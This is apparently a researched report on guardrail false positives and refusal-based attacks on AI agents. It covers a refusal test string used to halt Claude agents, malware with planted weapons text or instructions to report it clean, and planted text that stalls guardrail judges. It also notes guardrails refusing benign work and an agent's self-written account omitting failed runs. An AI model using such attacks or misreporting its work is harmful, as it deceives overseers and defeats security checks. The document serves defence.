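If each call has a 0.1% chance of triggering a stop (*p*), a run of 500 calls (*n*) has about a 39% chance of at least one stop, because 1 − (0.999)⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.39. At the same rate, the 161-call invoice run has about a 15% chance.

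Two papers on Anthropic's classifiers give rates for the formula. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an input classifier and an output classifier on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The classifiers raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for its final system, measured on real traffic in the first week of use. That system runs a first check that takes little compute on everything, and a second check that takes more compute on whatever looks suspicious.

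In the 2025 paper, the researchers also limited false positives when they chose the classifiers' thresholds. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate of an unguarded model. On single questions from the same collection, the limit was 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the limit was an increase of 5 percentage points. These limits are not measured rates, but they give an idea of what the researchers considered acceptable.

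| Rate per call | Origin of the rate | Chance of a stop in 40 calls | In 161 calls | In 500 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Real traffic, 2026 paper | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| 0.1% | Illustration | 4% | 15% | 39% |
| 0.38% | Added refusals on Claude.ai, 2025 paper | 14% | 46% | 85% |
| 0.5% | Limit for longer conversations, 2025 paper | 18% | 55% | 92% |
| 5% | Limit for single questions, 2025 paper | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

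At the lowest rate, 0.05% per call, a company that runs the invoice agent on 260 working days a year would have about 20 interrupted runs. The chance of a stop in any one run would stay below 1% only if the guardrail wrongly stopped no more than about one call in 16,000.

The table treats every rate as a false-positive rate per call, which is not quite what the papers measured. Anthropic's classifiers presumably refused some people who were seeking dangerous help, so the two rates from real traffic include correct refusals. The 0.38% is also a share of conversations, many of which contain several calls. If the whole invoice run counted as one conversation, the same figure would imply a 0.38% chance of a stop instead of 46%. The run is much longer than a typical chat, so the true chance for similar material probably lies between the two.

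### Why calls are not independent

Successive calls in an agent's task share most of their text, so false positives tend to cluster. Ten false positives in one task interrupt only that task, while ten spread across ten tasks could interrupt all of them.

If the average stop rate per call is *p*, the chance of at least one stop in *n* calls is between *p* and *n* × *p*, however the calls are related. For the invoice run with *p* at 0.1%, the limits are 0.1% and 16.1%, so the formula's 15% is nearly the worst case for that rate. If the four calls for each invoice always pass or fail together, and the invoices are independent of one another, the agent has 41 independent chances of being stopped instead of 161, counting the call for the report. The probability of a stop then falls to about 4%.

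Even when calls share text, the classifier rescores a borderline passage whenever the text around it changes. In the example, the testers' line items were in the input for calls 90 and 91 without triggering the classifier, which fired only when the model repeated them in an email on call 92. The longer a borderline passage stays in the history, the more chances it has to cross the threshold.

### Why rates for chat may not apply to agents

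The average rate can also hide large differences between customers. Suppose that 99% of companies never have a false positive, while the guardrail wrongly stops 5% of calls at the remaining 1%. If all of them make the same number of calls, the average is 0.05%, the same as in the 2026 paper. Applying the formula to that average gives a loss of about 8% of 161-call runs at every company, but 99 companies out of 100 would lose none and the other would lose almost all of them. A security firm or a biology laboratory could easily be the one affected, because its ordinary documents resemble the material that classifiers look for.

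The 2025 classifiers also had a narrower purpose than the classifier in the example. They mainly guarded against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the stop at invoice 23 would come from a classifier for cyberattacks. A rate measured for one subject is weak evidence about the rate for another.

Agents also process different text from chat assistants. The conversations in the 2025 sample came from users of Claude.ai's free and Pro plans, who mostly type their own questions. An agent reads whatever its tools return, such as error logs, source code, contracts and other people's emails, and its user may never have seen any of it. This text is usually much longer, so a classifier has more passages to misclassify. However, an agent that processes 40 nearly identical electricity bills probably has a lower rate of stops than the average chat user.

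A company can get a more useful figure by counting refusals in its own agents' logs, and Anthropic advises developers to track how often refusals occur. The count should include both refused calls and interrupted tasks, because a program that keeps retrying after invoice 23 can record dozens of refusals for one interrupted task.

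## A documented test string that halted agents, 2025 to May 2026

Anthropic's guide to handling refusals gave developers a fixed string of characters that reliably caused a refusal, so they could test their refusal-handling code. Testing with a dangerous request would have meant breaking the provider's rules, and the classifier might still have let the request through. In January 2026 people began to point out that the string also worked when Claude read it in somebody else's text. Until Anthropic changed this in the spring, a stranger who could get text in front of a Claude agent could often stop it by including the string.

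### How the test feature became a trigger

As of September 2025, Anthropic's guide told developers to send the string "as your prompt". It didn't cover what would happen if the string appeared in text the developer hadn't written.

On January 20, 2026, Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec, passed on a report from the social network Bluesky that the string broke Claude. Apparently, a user only had to give Claude a link to Anthropic's documentation page and ask what it was. Moratti expected people to put the string in malware to prevent analysis, or to use it against programs that collect web pages for Claude.

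In *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Nick Frichette credits the original post to Austin Parker and a second documented string to Moratti. Frichette's article was out by January 26, when PentesterLab recommended it in *LLMs, WAF Bypass, LLMs* (2026) and mentioned that the trick was already on LinkedIn. When he put the first string in a file, Claude stopped as soon as it read the file. The second string, which tests a different feature, rarely had any effect in his trials.

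Frichette also suggested that a customer of a shared service could use the string in their own sessions to keep an automated compliance check from finishing. Frichette added that an attacker could use it to find out whether a product runs on Claude, since other companies' models wouldn't react to it.

In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Lukasz Olejnik considers an automated assessment in which a program gives a model source code and lets it choose which checks to run. If the code contains the string, the model's first response ends before it has chosen any, so the program runs no checks and collects no evidence. Unless the program treats the stop as an error, its record may look like that of a completed assessment. Olejnik noted that dangerous-sounding words can also cause refusals, but less predictably, because the outcome depends on the provider's policy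 and the surrounding text.

Kyle Kingsbury, who blogs as Aphyr, showed that the string worked from a public web page. When he asked Claude about a page that contained it, the chat paused with a notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged the chat. The string worked only in some parts of a page. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of the current one, so a newly added string could take days to have an effect.

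In all these cases, Anthropic's check responded to the string regardless of who had supplied it. A reader quoted in Tildes' *Blocking Claude* suggested that Anthropic could respond to the string in a prompt and ignore it in a tool result. That would have protected an agent that fetched a web page with a tool, but not a program that pasted a customer's email into the prompt, because Anthropic receives the developer's words and the customer's as one message. A separate test setting in the request would have protected both, since an email or a web page can't change the settings of the request that carries it.

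### The comparison with the EICAR test file

Several people compared the string to the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus products deliberately detect. *Throwback Thursday* (Grooten, 2018) explains that the testing lab at Virus Bulletin, a security publication, scans this file as one of its first steps in setting up a product. The lab can then confirm, without handling real malware, that the product works. Claude's test string could be used in the same way to test refusal handling.

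The EICAR file has a much narrower definition, however. According to EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, the 68 test characters must come at the start of the file, only blank space may follow them, and the file can't exceed 128 characters. A long report that quotes the characters in its third paragraph doesn't meet this definition, so a product that follows it doesn't need to react. Claude's string worked in the middle of a long document, and Moratti's example suggests that even the page explaining the string could have the same effect.

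An antivirus program that detects the test file can isolate it and go on to the next file, but Claude's string ended the response. Because the string stayed in the conversation history, it could also make Claude keep refusing.

### The agent that stopped on its Wikipedia talk page

The best-documented use of the string against an agent was on Wikipedia in March 2026. An agent built on Claude, using the account TomWikiAssist, had been writing articles on topics such as AI safety. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that volunteers flagged one of the articles as AI-generated on March 6 and that the agent's replies confirmed it. An editor then posted the string on the account's talk page, where editors leave public messages for one another. The agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account.

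TomWikiAssist's *The Refusal String Attack*, a blog post the agent generated, describes the same events from the operator's side. A scheduled program regularly had the agent read its talk page, and each run ended when the agent reached the string. The program recorded no error, but its logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, so the operator suspected the agent's own behavior and removed its Wikipedia task. The runs kept failing, probably because the history saved from earlier runs still contained the string. Finding the cause took twelve hours, according to the post. The operator then added code to replace the string before it reached the model, and cleared the history.

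Less than a week after the block, the editor who had imposed it asked on the talk page what the agent was for, and the agent answered. Another editor posted the string again, but this time it did not halt the agent, which posted a complaint about that editor's conduct. The editor searched the public record of the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

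The Wikipedian's account is good evidence that the first string stopped the agent. The block alone can't explain the agent's silence, because blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, as this agent later did. The code change also explains why the same string failed the second time. News coverage adds little evidence, since Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) relies largely on the agent's own posts.

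Those posts are a weaker source, because a language model wrote them and they aren't fully consistent. TomWikiAssist's *The Interrogation* (2026), dated March 12, mentions both postings of the string and states that it "doesn't affect my responses". That may have been true by then, but the post omits the runs that failed after the first posting. The agent's own account is the only source for the twelve hours of debugging and the contents of the logs. The operator hadn't replied to The Wikipedian's questions by the time it published.

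### Malware and websites

There is much less evidence from malware. Frichette lists a case called "Vibe reversing" as an example of the technique in the wild but doesn't describe it. The listing suggests that someone put the string in malware, as Moratti had predicted. It doesn't show whether the string ever stopped an analyst's tool, or even whether that tool used Claude.

Website owners, by contrast, used the string openly. Kingsbury added it to every page of his blog because he was receiving so much spam written by language models. A personal site, monochrome scarab lineart's *of agents and refusals* (2026), displayed it on February 13 and noted that it had circulated a couple of days before. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one commenter linked to an open-source project where he had placed the string and said he had no idea whether it was useful.

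These examples prove that people published the string, but not that it kept Claude away. Kingsbury's test shows that the string could end a chat about a page, but it doesn't show that he received less spam. The string had no effect on spammers who used another company's model, and it also stopped ordinary readers from using Claude to summarize a post.

One of Kingsbury's readers complained that publicizing the method would lead someone to release a tool that strips out the string. Kingsbury replied that anyone who wanted secrecy should ask Anthropic to remove the string from its documentation. Another reader guessed that Anthropic would do so within about two days.

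### Whose fault the stops were

Frichette argues that the string was an integration risk, "not a vulnerability in Claude itself", and that the risk arises when developers put untrusted text into a model's input without safeguards. This is a good argument because the string behaved as Anthropic's documentation described, and the guide told developers to detect refusals and reset the conversation afterward. The Wikipedia agent's operator got it running again by changing his own code, without Anthropic's help.

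But the argument doesn't fit Anthropic's own products. Kingsbury's chat stopped in Claude's chat service, where users have no code to change, and Frichette found that the string also affected Claude Code. Developers are also hard to fault for letting an agent read untrusted text when its job is to read web pages or sort customers' messages. They could have filtered out the string, but only if they knew that a feature described as a test for prompts would also respond to text from strangers.

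The flaw was in the guardrail that Anthropic ran around the model. Frichette is right that it wasn't in the model itself, since the model's judgment had little to do with the halts. Developers were responsible for much of what followed, for example by writing programs that recorded no error or kept sending the same history. With better code, the Wikipedia agent would still have lost one run, but not half a day.

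### Filtering the string and pruning the history

Frichette and Olejnik both recommended removing the string from outside text before it reaches the model. This filtering is very easy because the string is fixed and has no legitimate use in a web page or an invoice, but developers still made mistakes.

On March 13, the agent's account on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed adding such a filter to NanoClaw, the program that ran the agent. The proposal, clawtom's *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook* (2026), stated that the filter had caught the string in a live attack. A reviewer found that the submitted version returned its cleaned copy of each web page under the wrong field name, so NanoClaw discarded the copy and gave the model the original. If the operator's own fix protected the agent on Wikipedia, it must have worked differently. A corrected version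 followed the next day, still without automated tests.

The reviewer also warned that slightly altered versions of the string would get past the filter, which looked for an exact match. This matters only if an altered string still stops Claude, which the reviewer didn't test. A more practical limit is that the filter covered only web pages and search results, so the string could still reach the model in a local file.

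In a session published on Traces, an AI coding assistant examined the code of Clawdbot, a personal assistant program later renamed OpenClaw. It reported that Clawdbot removed the string from the user's latest message but not from earlier ones. If that is correct, a string already in the history would have continued to cause refusals.

Pruning the history deals with that problem, and Frichette advised developers to keep as little of it as they can. He also suggested an alert for sudden increases in refusals, which might have shortened the search in the Wikipedia case. For work in batches, Olejnik recommended keeping each item separate so that one refusal can't stop the others. If a document stops its own assessment, he suggested that the program mark the assessment as incomplete and try another method, such as a filter that doesn't use a language model.

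TomWikiAssist's post proposed fetching a page in one process and reasoning about it in another. If the fetching process dies, the string never reaches the reasoning process. This protects the agent only if the fetching process also sends the page to Claude. A process that only downloads the page will keep running and pass the string along.

### What the patch changed

Frichette added a notice to his article that Anthropic had patched the behavior as of May 2026 and that the string no longer worked. The change may have come earlier for some models. In the Hacker News discussion, which DEV Community dates to April 30, a user reported that Claude Opus 4.7 continued normally after receiving the string and could repeat it. By May the string had also disappeared from Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation.

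The patch stopped strangers from using this string against any Claude agent, including agents whose developers had never heard of it. Conversations that were stuck only because of the string should have started working again. The copies people had put on their websites no longer kept Claude away. Developers lost a convenient test, and as of November 2026 Anthropic's guide to refusals didn't offer a replacement.

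Anthropic's classifiers still evaluate text that comes from outsiders, so persistent refusal remains possible. Other Anthropic software had a similar weakness that spring. In April, a user found that Claude Code had charged him an extra $200.98, although 86% of his weekly allowance remained. He traced the charges to particular wording in the project's commit history. Days later, people on Hacker News reported that a certain product name in a project's history could disconnect Claude Code or use up a session's allowance, though others couldn't reproduce this. The cause looks like a faulty billing rule, not a safety guardrail, but commenters noted that maintainers hostile to AI could use it to drive Claude users away.

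An attacker also doesn't need a reserved string if ordinary text can trigger a classifier. The malware described in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) used text about prohibited subjects instead, which the patch didn't address.

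## Malware written to make AI scanners refuse, June to September 2026

In June 2026, security companies found malware that contained text about nuclear and biological weapons, apparently so that AI scanners would refuse to examine it. Unlike Anthropic's test string, this method relies on the guardrails that keep models from helping people build weapons, and a provider can't simply remove those guardrails.

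Many software teams now have a language model read a package, a ready-made bundle of code from a public collection, before they install it. Attackers usually obfuscate malicious code, scrambling it to hide its purpose, but models can often work out what the code does, or at least recognize that something is wrong with it. By 2025, according to Check Point, some malware analysts had set up models such as OpenAI's o3 as agents that operate the analysis tools.

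### From a false verdict to no verdict

Attackers first tried to make AI scanners give wrong answers. The Stack covered malware containing a message that told the model to report finding nothing. This consistently failed in production systems with even basic checks. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported that the page for a scam glasses ad contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad, but it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker.

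An attacker who wants a false verdict has to get the model to contradict the evidence in the code. A refusal may be easier to get, because a guardrail can trigger even when the model has recognized the malware. But the refusal only helps the attacker if the next program treats "no answer" as "nothing found".

Suppose a company has a program that checks every new package before its developers can install it. The program sends the code to a model, asks for a list of anything suspicious, and approves the package if the list is empty. When a guardrail stops the response, the program gets no list. If the program doesn't distinguish a missing list from an empty one, it counts zero suspicious items and approves the package.

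Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) lists this mistake and the false clean verdict as the two ways planted text can get malware past an AI scanner. In both cases the company installs the package, but a refusal leaves no wrong verdict for anyone to find later.

### The Hades packages

Shai-Hulud is a family of self-spreading malware (worms) that steals developers' passwords and access keys. Many versions use these credentials to publish infected copies of other packages. It appeared in September 2025 on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, and later spread to PyPI, the Python equivalent. On May 12, 2026, the group behind it published the complete source code, so Zscaler is unsure who was responsible for the later attacks.

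The Hades variant is named after a label on the public repositories where it stores stolen data. On June 7, the security company Socket announced that it had found 37 infected files from 19 PyPI packages, SC Media reported. A day later, Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* added another 23. Some were infected versions of real packages that researchers use to study genes and patients' symptoms. Others had names resembling popular tools for building websites and AI applications. The malware searched for credentials on developers' computers and on the automated systems that build and publish software.

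Socket counted 471 infected files in the wider campaign, 411 on npm and 60 on PyPI. Far fewer are known to have contained text aimed at AI models. JFrog (2026), which sells tools for managing and checking packages, found such text in four PyPI packages. StepSecurity (2026) listed seven others with an identical payload (the part of the malware that does the damage) that began with such text.

These companies disagreed about what the text was for. Socket described fake system instructions mixed with forbidden subjects, and thought they could cause a refusal, confuse the model or lead it to a premature verdict. StepSecurity described a plain instruction to ignore the code and report the package as clean. JFrog at first thought the text was meant to override the safety rules of AI coding assistants that load the infected file. The companies may have examined different variants, or the attackers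 may have wanted several of these effects. Hades is good evidence that malware authors wrote text for AI models to read, but weaker evidence that all of them wanted a refusal.

### One file, several models

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) described a sample on June 15 that more clearly suggests the attacker meant to trigger a refusal. Cohen, a researcher at JFrog, examined an infected package from the latest Shai-Hulud wave. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data for other code to use, yet it ran a program as soon as someone installed it. The file opened with text resembling classified weapons documents, followed by an ordinary obfuscated payload. Because the text didn't ask the scanner to judge the package safe, Cohen concluded that the attacker wanted to keep the scanner from reaching any verdict.

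Cohen's team gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them: through chatbots and the programming interface (API), inside the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local computer.

| Model and setup | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every setup | Guardrail blocked the analysis |
| Gemini, through the API | Guardrail blocked the analysis |
| Gemini, in its chatbot | Identified the malware |
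| ChatGPT | Identified the malware and the planted text |
| DeepSeek | Identified the malware and the planted text |
| Qwen, on a local computer | Identified the malware and the planted text |

As their responses appeared, the blocked models began to point out the suspicious code, and even the planted text, but the guardrail then replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal. These were hard stops, so a more capable model behind the same guardrail wouldn't have helped. Moving the text within the file wouldn't have helped either because, as Cohen explains, the guardrail evaluates the whole input.

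A team could have tested the file in Gemini's chatbot, got a correct analysis, and then built a scanner on the Gemini API that returned nothing for the same file. Any test therefore has to use the same setup as the finished scanner.

The comparison covers one file, so it can't show which provider's models are better for malware analysis in general. Different text might have stopped ChatGPT and not Claude. Cohen expects the results to change as vendors adjust their guardrails. In August, while hosted models were refusing requests from incident responders, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which The Hacker News' *Threat Research* describes as trained to refuse fewer security tasks. It's unclear whether that training would help with Cohen's file, because the planted text was about weapons rather than hacking, and a guardrail outside the model may trigger regardless of how the model was trained.

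### GuardBreaker

By the end of August, the security company ESET had found a much simpler example in an attack by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, on a target in Ukraine. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, the group usually targets transportation and energy, and has handed targets over to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

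The attackers put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a comment, which is text the computer skips when it runs the code. The rest of the script downloaded and installed MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that brings in more malware. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

ESET takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 thought the target's defenses might include an AI system. This is plausible because the group had also checked for well-known analysis tools in other recent attacks. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the attackers may have included it without knowing how the target scanned its files.

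### No known defeats in the field

None of these companies reports that planted text got malware past an AI scanner in actual use. ESET calls GuardBreaker an attempt, and Cohen's blocked responses came from his company's own tests. Defenders also found many of the infected packages quickly. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) describes six packages that attackers published within a minute on June 8 and Endor Labs quarantined within half an hour.

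Socket's AI scanner flagged a malicious package called langchain-core-mcp, but it may never have encountered the forbidden text. The package contained only a loader that searched the computer for the file in which Socket found the text, not the file itself. The detection therefore doesn't answer a Schneier on Security reader's question about whether the text had failed to stop the scanner.

The lack of reported defeats is only modestly reassuring. If a scanner misreads a refusal and approves the package, the approval looks routine in its records, and the company has no reason to look again unless it discovers the malware some other way.

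### Other reasons scanners miss malware

An AI scanner can miss malware without refusing anything. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), published in April, gives the most detailed measurements of this. Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on its network, had found scripts with thousands of lines of comments in several languages assuring AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Its researchers took 100 scripts already confirmed as malicious or abusive, added between 1 and 1,000 such comments to each, and collected 18,400 responses from seven models.

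Most of the models were hard to fool in this way. With 20 comments, one of the cheaper models detected 67% of the scripts, down from 90%, but four of the seven models detected more than they had with no comments. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven detected more than with none, and many responses treated the repeated assurances as a sign of fraud.

Cloudflare also reports that detection fell from an average of 67.3% to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of a file, and rose to about 98% or more when they made up over a quarter. It concludes that a few inconspicuous comments work best. However, the same number of comments is a smaller share of a large file, and large files were already much harder for the models. Cloudflare's results by file size suggest that this explains much of the difference:

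| File size | Scripts | Detected without added comments | Detected with 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Within each size group, the comments changed detection by at most about 7 percentage points, and the largest change comes from only three scripts. File size changed detection by more than 80 points. Some of the largest files were too long for a model to take in at once, so the researchers had to shorten them. In others, the model received the malicious lines but missed them among thousands of lines of ordinary code.

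Refusals played a small part in this study. When a script contained 1,000 comments, two of the three most advanced models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Cloudflare doesn't report how often this happened, and it excluded malformed responses when it compared results by share of comments. The comments also claimed that the code was safe, whereas the June malware contained text about weapons. Cloudflare ran the models on its own platform, and it notes that other providers may process requests and responses in ways that its results don't reflect. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how often text about weapons would trigger a provider's guardrail.

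A program can detect a refusal or a garbled response because the expected verdict is missing. But a model that overlooks malicious code in a 4 MB file returns a normal verdict of "benign", which no rule about refusals will catch. By Cloudflare's figures, large files are a more serious problem for AI scanners than the planted comments were. ESET mentions an npm package that apparently tried to exploit this weakness by repeating one stock phrase tens of thousands of times, to use up the model's capacity before it reached the malicious script.

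There is little evidence that people often cause refusals on purpose on web pages either. Unit 42's March 2026 report has a category for such attempts, "AI access restriction", but gives no count for it. The three most common aims were making a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%), so the share for access restriction can't be higher than 9.5%. None of the 12 cases the report describes in detail belongs to the category.

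### What to do with a refused file

Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a null result and sending the file to static analysis, a sandbox or a person. Zscaler and ESET give similar advice. The scanning program can follow this advice by approving a file only after receiving a complete response with an explicit verdict. Refusals, timeouts and garbled replies would then all lead to further checks, and the developer wouldn't have to anticipate every way a response can fail.

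Static analysis examines code without running it. Socket stresses that the planted text in Hades is no "magical bypass" against such tools, since they can search for known patterns, measure how scrambled the code is or undo the scrambling, whatever text a comment contains. The signs that gave away Cohen's sample could also be detected without a language model. The package ran a program during installation, which a package of type definitions had no reason to do, decoded and ran a large scrambled block, and required an unrelated piece of software.

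This is a strong reply for the known cases, but static analysis also has gaps. Teams began using models partly because fixed rules handle obfuscated code poorly. Some Hades packages hid the malicious step in a compiled file, where a review of the Python source wouldn't find it. The langchain-core-mcp package could evade a scanner that looks for the loader and the payload together.

A sandbox, an isolated computer that runs a suspicious program and records what it does, can help with such packages. It can record the behavior of even a compiled file, provided the file runs. However, malware can check for signs that it is being examined, as UAC-0099's did, and may then do nothing. A sandbox report of no suspicious behavior therefore does not prove that a file is harmless.

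Avoiding the refusal would be better still. Cloudflare advises removing comments before the model reads a script. That would have removed the planted text in both Hades and GuardBreaker, but it wouldn't remove text in the working parts of a program. Cohen also suggests telling the model to treat the file purely as data, but this wouldn't hide the text from a guardrail that checks the whole input. ESET advises against letting any single model decide that code is safe. In Cohen's test, ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen would have supplied the missing verdict.

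The company should still keep the original file, comments included, because the planted text is a clue. Cohen argues that text written to manipulate a scanner is a reason for suspicion whatever the scanner concludes. Ordinary code has little need for a passage about weapons. But legitimate authors also write for AI readers. Unit 42's article on planted instructions begins with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the examples in it, and Cloudflare warns against penalizing honest AI projects for overly detailed notes to models. Such text justifies examining a package more closely, but it shouldn't be enough to classify it as malicious.

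Having a person review every refusal could become expensive, although there appear to be no published figures. If a company scans 2,000 files a day, guardrails stop 1% of them, and each takes half an hour to review, the reviews would take ten hours of work a day. ESET also warns that attackers could steer AI agents toward actions that require human review and take advantage of the delay. A company that reviews every refusal by hand would be safe from misread refusals but might keep its developers waiting.

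The cheaper checks should therefore run first, and a person should examine only the files that remain unresolved. Juraj Janosik, who heads AI at ESET, told Help Net Security that some conventional layers may be more economical and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells such layers and so has an interest in saying this, but the June cases support his claim. If static analysis runs on every file, a refusal does no additional harm when that analysis has already found the malware.

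Waiting can also replace some of the human work. Zscaler recommends a cooldown period before anyone can install a newly released package, and JFrog reports that customers who blocked very new packages were protected because JFrog had flagged all the hijacked ones within 24 hours. A company could hold a refused package for a few days while other people examine it. The delay does little harm for a routine update, but is riskier when the new version fixes a security flaw that attackers are already using. Waiting would do little against something like GuardBreaker, because when attackers send a script to a single target, other companies may never receive a copy to examine.

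## Stalled guardrails and failures that spread between agents, 2025 to June 2026

The malware of June 2026 contained text meant to stop a single scanner. When several agents share a job, a guardrail can also delay agents that never read the planted text, because they need a stopped agent's output or are waiting for the same guardrail. Since 2025, researchers had studied how errors in general spread between agents, but had not looked at guardrail stops specifically. In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested guardrails directly and found that planted text could keep a guardrail reasoning for minutes without a verdict.

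### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, analyzed records of 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 kinds, which cover poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or careless checks of the results.

None of the 14 is a guardrail stop. The nearest, at 6.2%, is premature termination, in which a run ends before the job is done. This figure can't be used to estimate guardrail stops, because a run could end early either when a guardrail stops it or when an agent wrongly decides it has finished. The models are also old, and current ones probably fail less often.

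*MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a set of tests for multi-agent systems, helps explain why such failures are easy to miss. It reports that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal. Three other models asked to work out why runs had failed sometimes disagreed, even with identical inputs. A company that relies on a language model to review failed runs might therefore not learn that a guardrail caused them.

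*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents that estimated a probability for a prediction market. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had supplied any real evidence, and the pipeline produced a confident number anyway. This is a single case, and no guardrail was involved.

A hard stop could lead to the same result if the program passes an interrupted answer to the next agent without its stop reason.

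### OWASP's account of cascading failures

In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security weaknesses, released a list of ten risks for agents, which it says more than 100 industry experts helped develop (OWASP, 2025). The eighth risk is cascading failures, which Sotiropoulos (2026) defines in *Agentic Security* as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents, whose automatic actions increase the harm.

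His example is a detection agent that mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack. Other defense agents accept the alert and follow their standard procedures, shutting down services and isolating parts of the network, so the organization causes its own outage. This is similar to a guardrail's false positive, because a protective system reacts to something harmless and the reaction does the damage. But the false alert gives the other agents wrong information, while a hard stop gives them incomplete information or none.

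An October 2025 draft of OWASP's entry, Henderson and Nagpal's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, has more detail. It describes five attack scenarios, and in all of them the other agents trust a corrupted agent. In one, planted instructions in a financial news feed lead a market analysis agent to report false sentiment. A risk agent then raises the trading limits, and two more agents approve and carry out larger trades. The compliance monitor reports no violation because every trade is within the new limits. The draft mentions exhausted computing resources only in its closing list of related categories.

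One of the draft's observations does apply to guardrail stops: a failure can continue after someone removes the bad data, because agents may have saved plans or goals based on it. The Wikipedia agent had a similar problem in March 2026, when its saved history probably kept causing refusals.

There is little evidence that cascades are common in practice. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, their announcement of the list, that the ten risks "are not theoretical". They name a real incident or demonstrated attack for six of the risks, but not for cascading failures.

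Henderson and Nagpal recommend an automatic check at every handoff from one agent to another or to a tool. Such checks could have caught the false market report before it reached the risk agent. But work can also stall at each check, which the draft doesn't discuss.

### A guardrail that reaches no verdict

Zhou and colleagues studied language-model judges that read an agent's history and must return a verdict before the agent can act. If planted text resembles the kind of safety analysis the judge performs, the judge may treat it as part of its task and keep analyzing long after it would normally have decided, sometimes in a loop. Earlier methods of wasting a model's computing time, such as hiding a hard puzzle in a document, hardly affect a judge, because it inspects the puzzle without trying to solve it.

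The attacker has to publish something that an agent later reads, but can't see the guardrail's instructions, choose the agent's task or force the agent to open a particular page. The attacker also needs enough computing power to run a guardrail while preparing the text. Zhou and colleagues prepared their texts on one openly available guardrail model. The same texts made seven other models write 13 to 63 times as much analysis as they wrote for harmless text of the same length. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the increase was 27.7-fold, compared with at most 1.2-fold for six earlier methods.

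The 2024 attacks on Llama Guard worked only if the guardrail gave the wrong verdict, but a stalled guardrail can cause harm even when its verdict is correct, because the harm comes from the delay. If the program stops waiting before the verdict arrives, the check ends in a null result.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) had already described a similar problem, the "reflection loop trap", in which an attacker sends an AI system into endless self-analysis so that it can't make decisions in time. The guide applies this to agents, not to the guardrails around them. To prevent overload, it suggests limiting how many requests each agent can make, but that would do little against a single check that runs for several minutes.

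### How the delay spreads through three layouts

Zhou and colleagues built their multi-agent experiment with LangGraph, a popular framework for connecting agents, and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that can check messages before they reach the next agent. GPT-4o-mini ran the working agents, and Qwen3.5-Flash was the judge. The 25 tasks came from finance, healthcare, law, software development and intelligence gathering from public sources.

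The slowdown depended on how the planted text entered the system:

| Source of the planted text | Average slowdown of a check | Largest slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's output | 10.3 times | 106 times |
| A message between agents | 8.0 times | 148.2 times |
| Memory shared by the agents | 3.3 times | 27.8 times |
| The user's instruction | 1.6 times | 3.4 times |

The longest check took 730.8 seconds, just over 12 minutes. That was 148 times the normal duration, which implies that an ordinary check took about five seconds. This was an extreme case, but at the average slowdown for tool outputs and agent messages, a five-second check would still take 40 to 50 seconds, a serious delay if it happens at every message.

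The results also varied by subject. The judge produced 12.3 times as much text as usual on healthcare tasks, but only 1.3 times as much on legal ones. The 25 tasks covered five subjects, so each average is based on very few tasks, and the low legal figure doesn't show that law firms are safe.

In the parallel layout, one agent collected material and sent it to three specialists, each with its own guardrail check, so one planted document set off three long checks. If the checks run at the same time and take 50 seconds each, the specialists are delayed by 50 seconds, but the company pays for 150 seconds of computing. An agent that combines the specialists' answers can't start until the slowest check has finished.

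In the sequential layout, four agents worked one after another, with a check between stages. The delays add up, so three 50-second checks would delay the last agent by two and a half minutes, provided the planted text survives each agent's rewriting. If a check blocks the material, the pipeline halts and the remaining agents never start.

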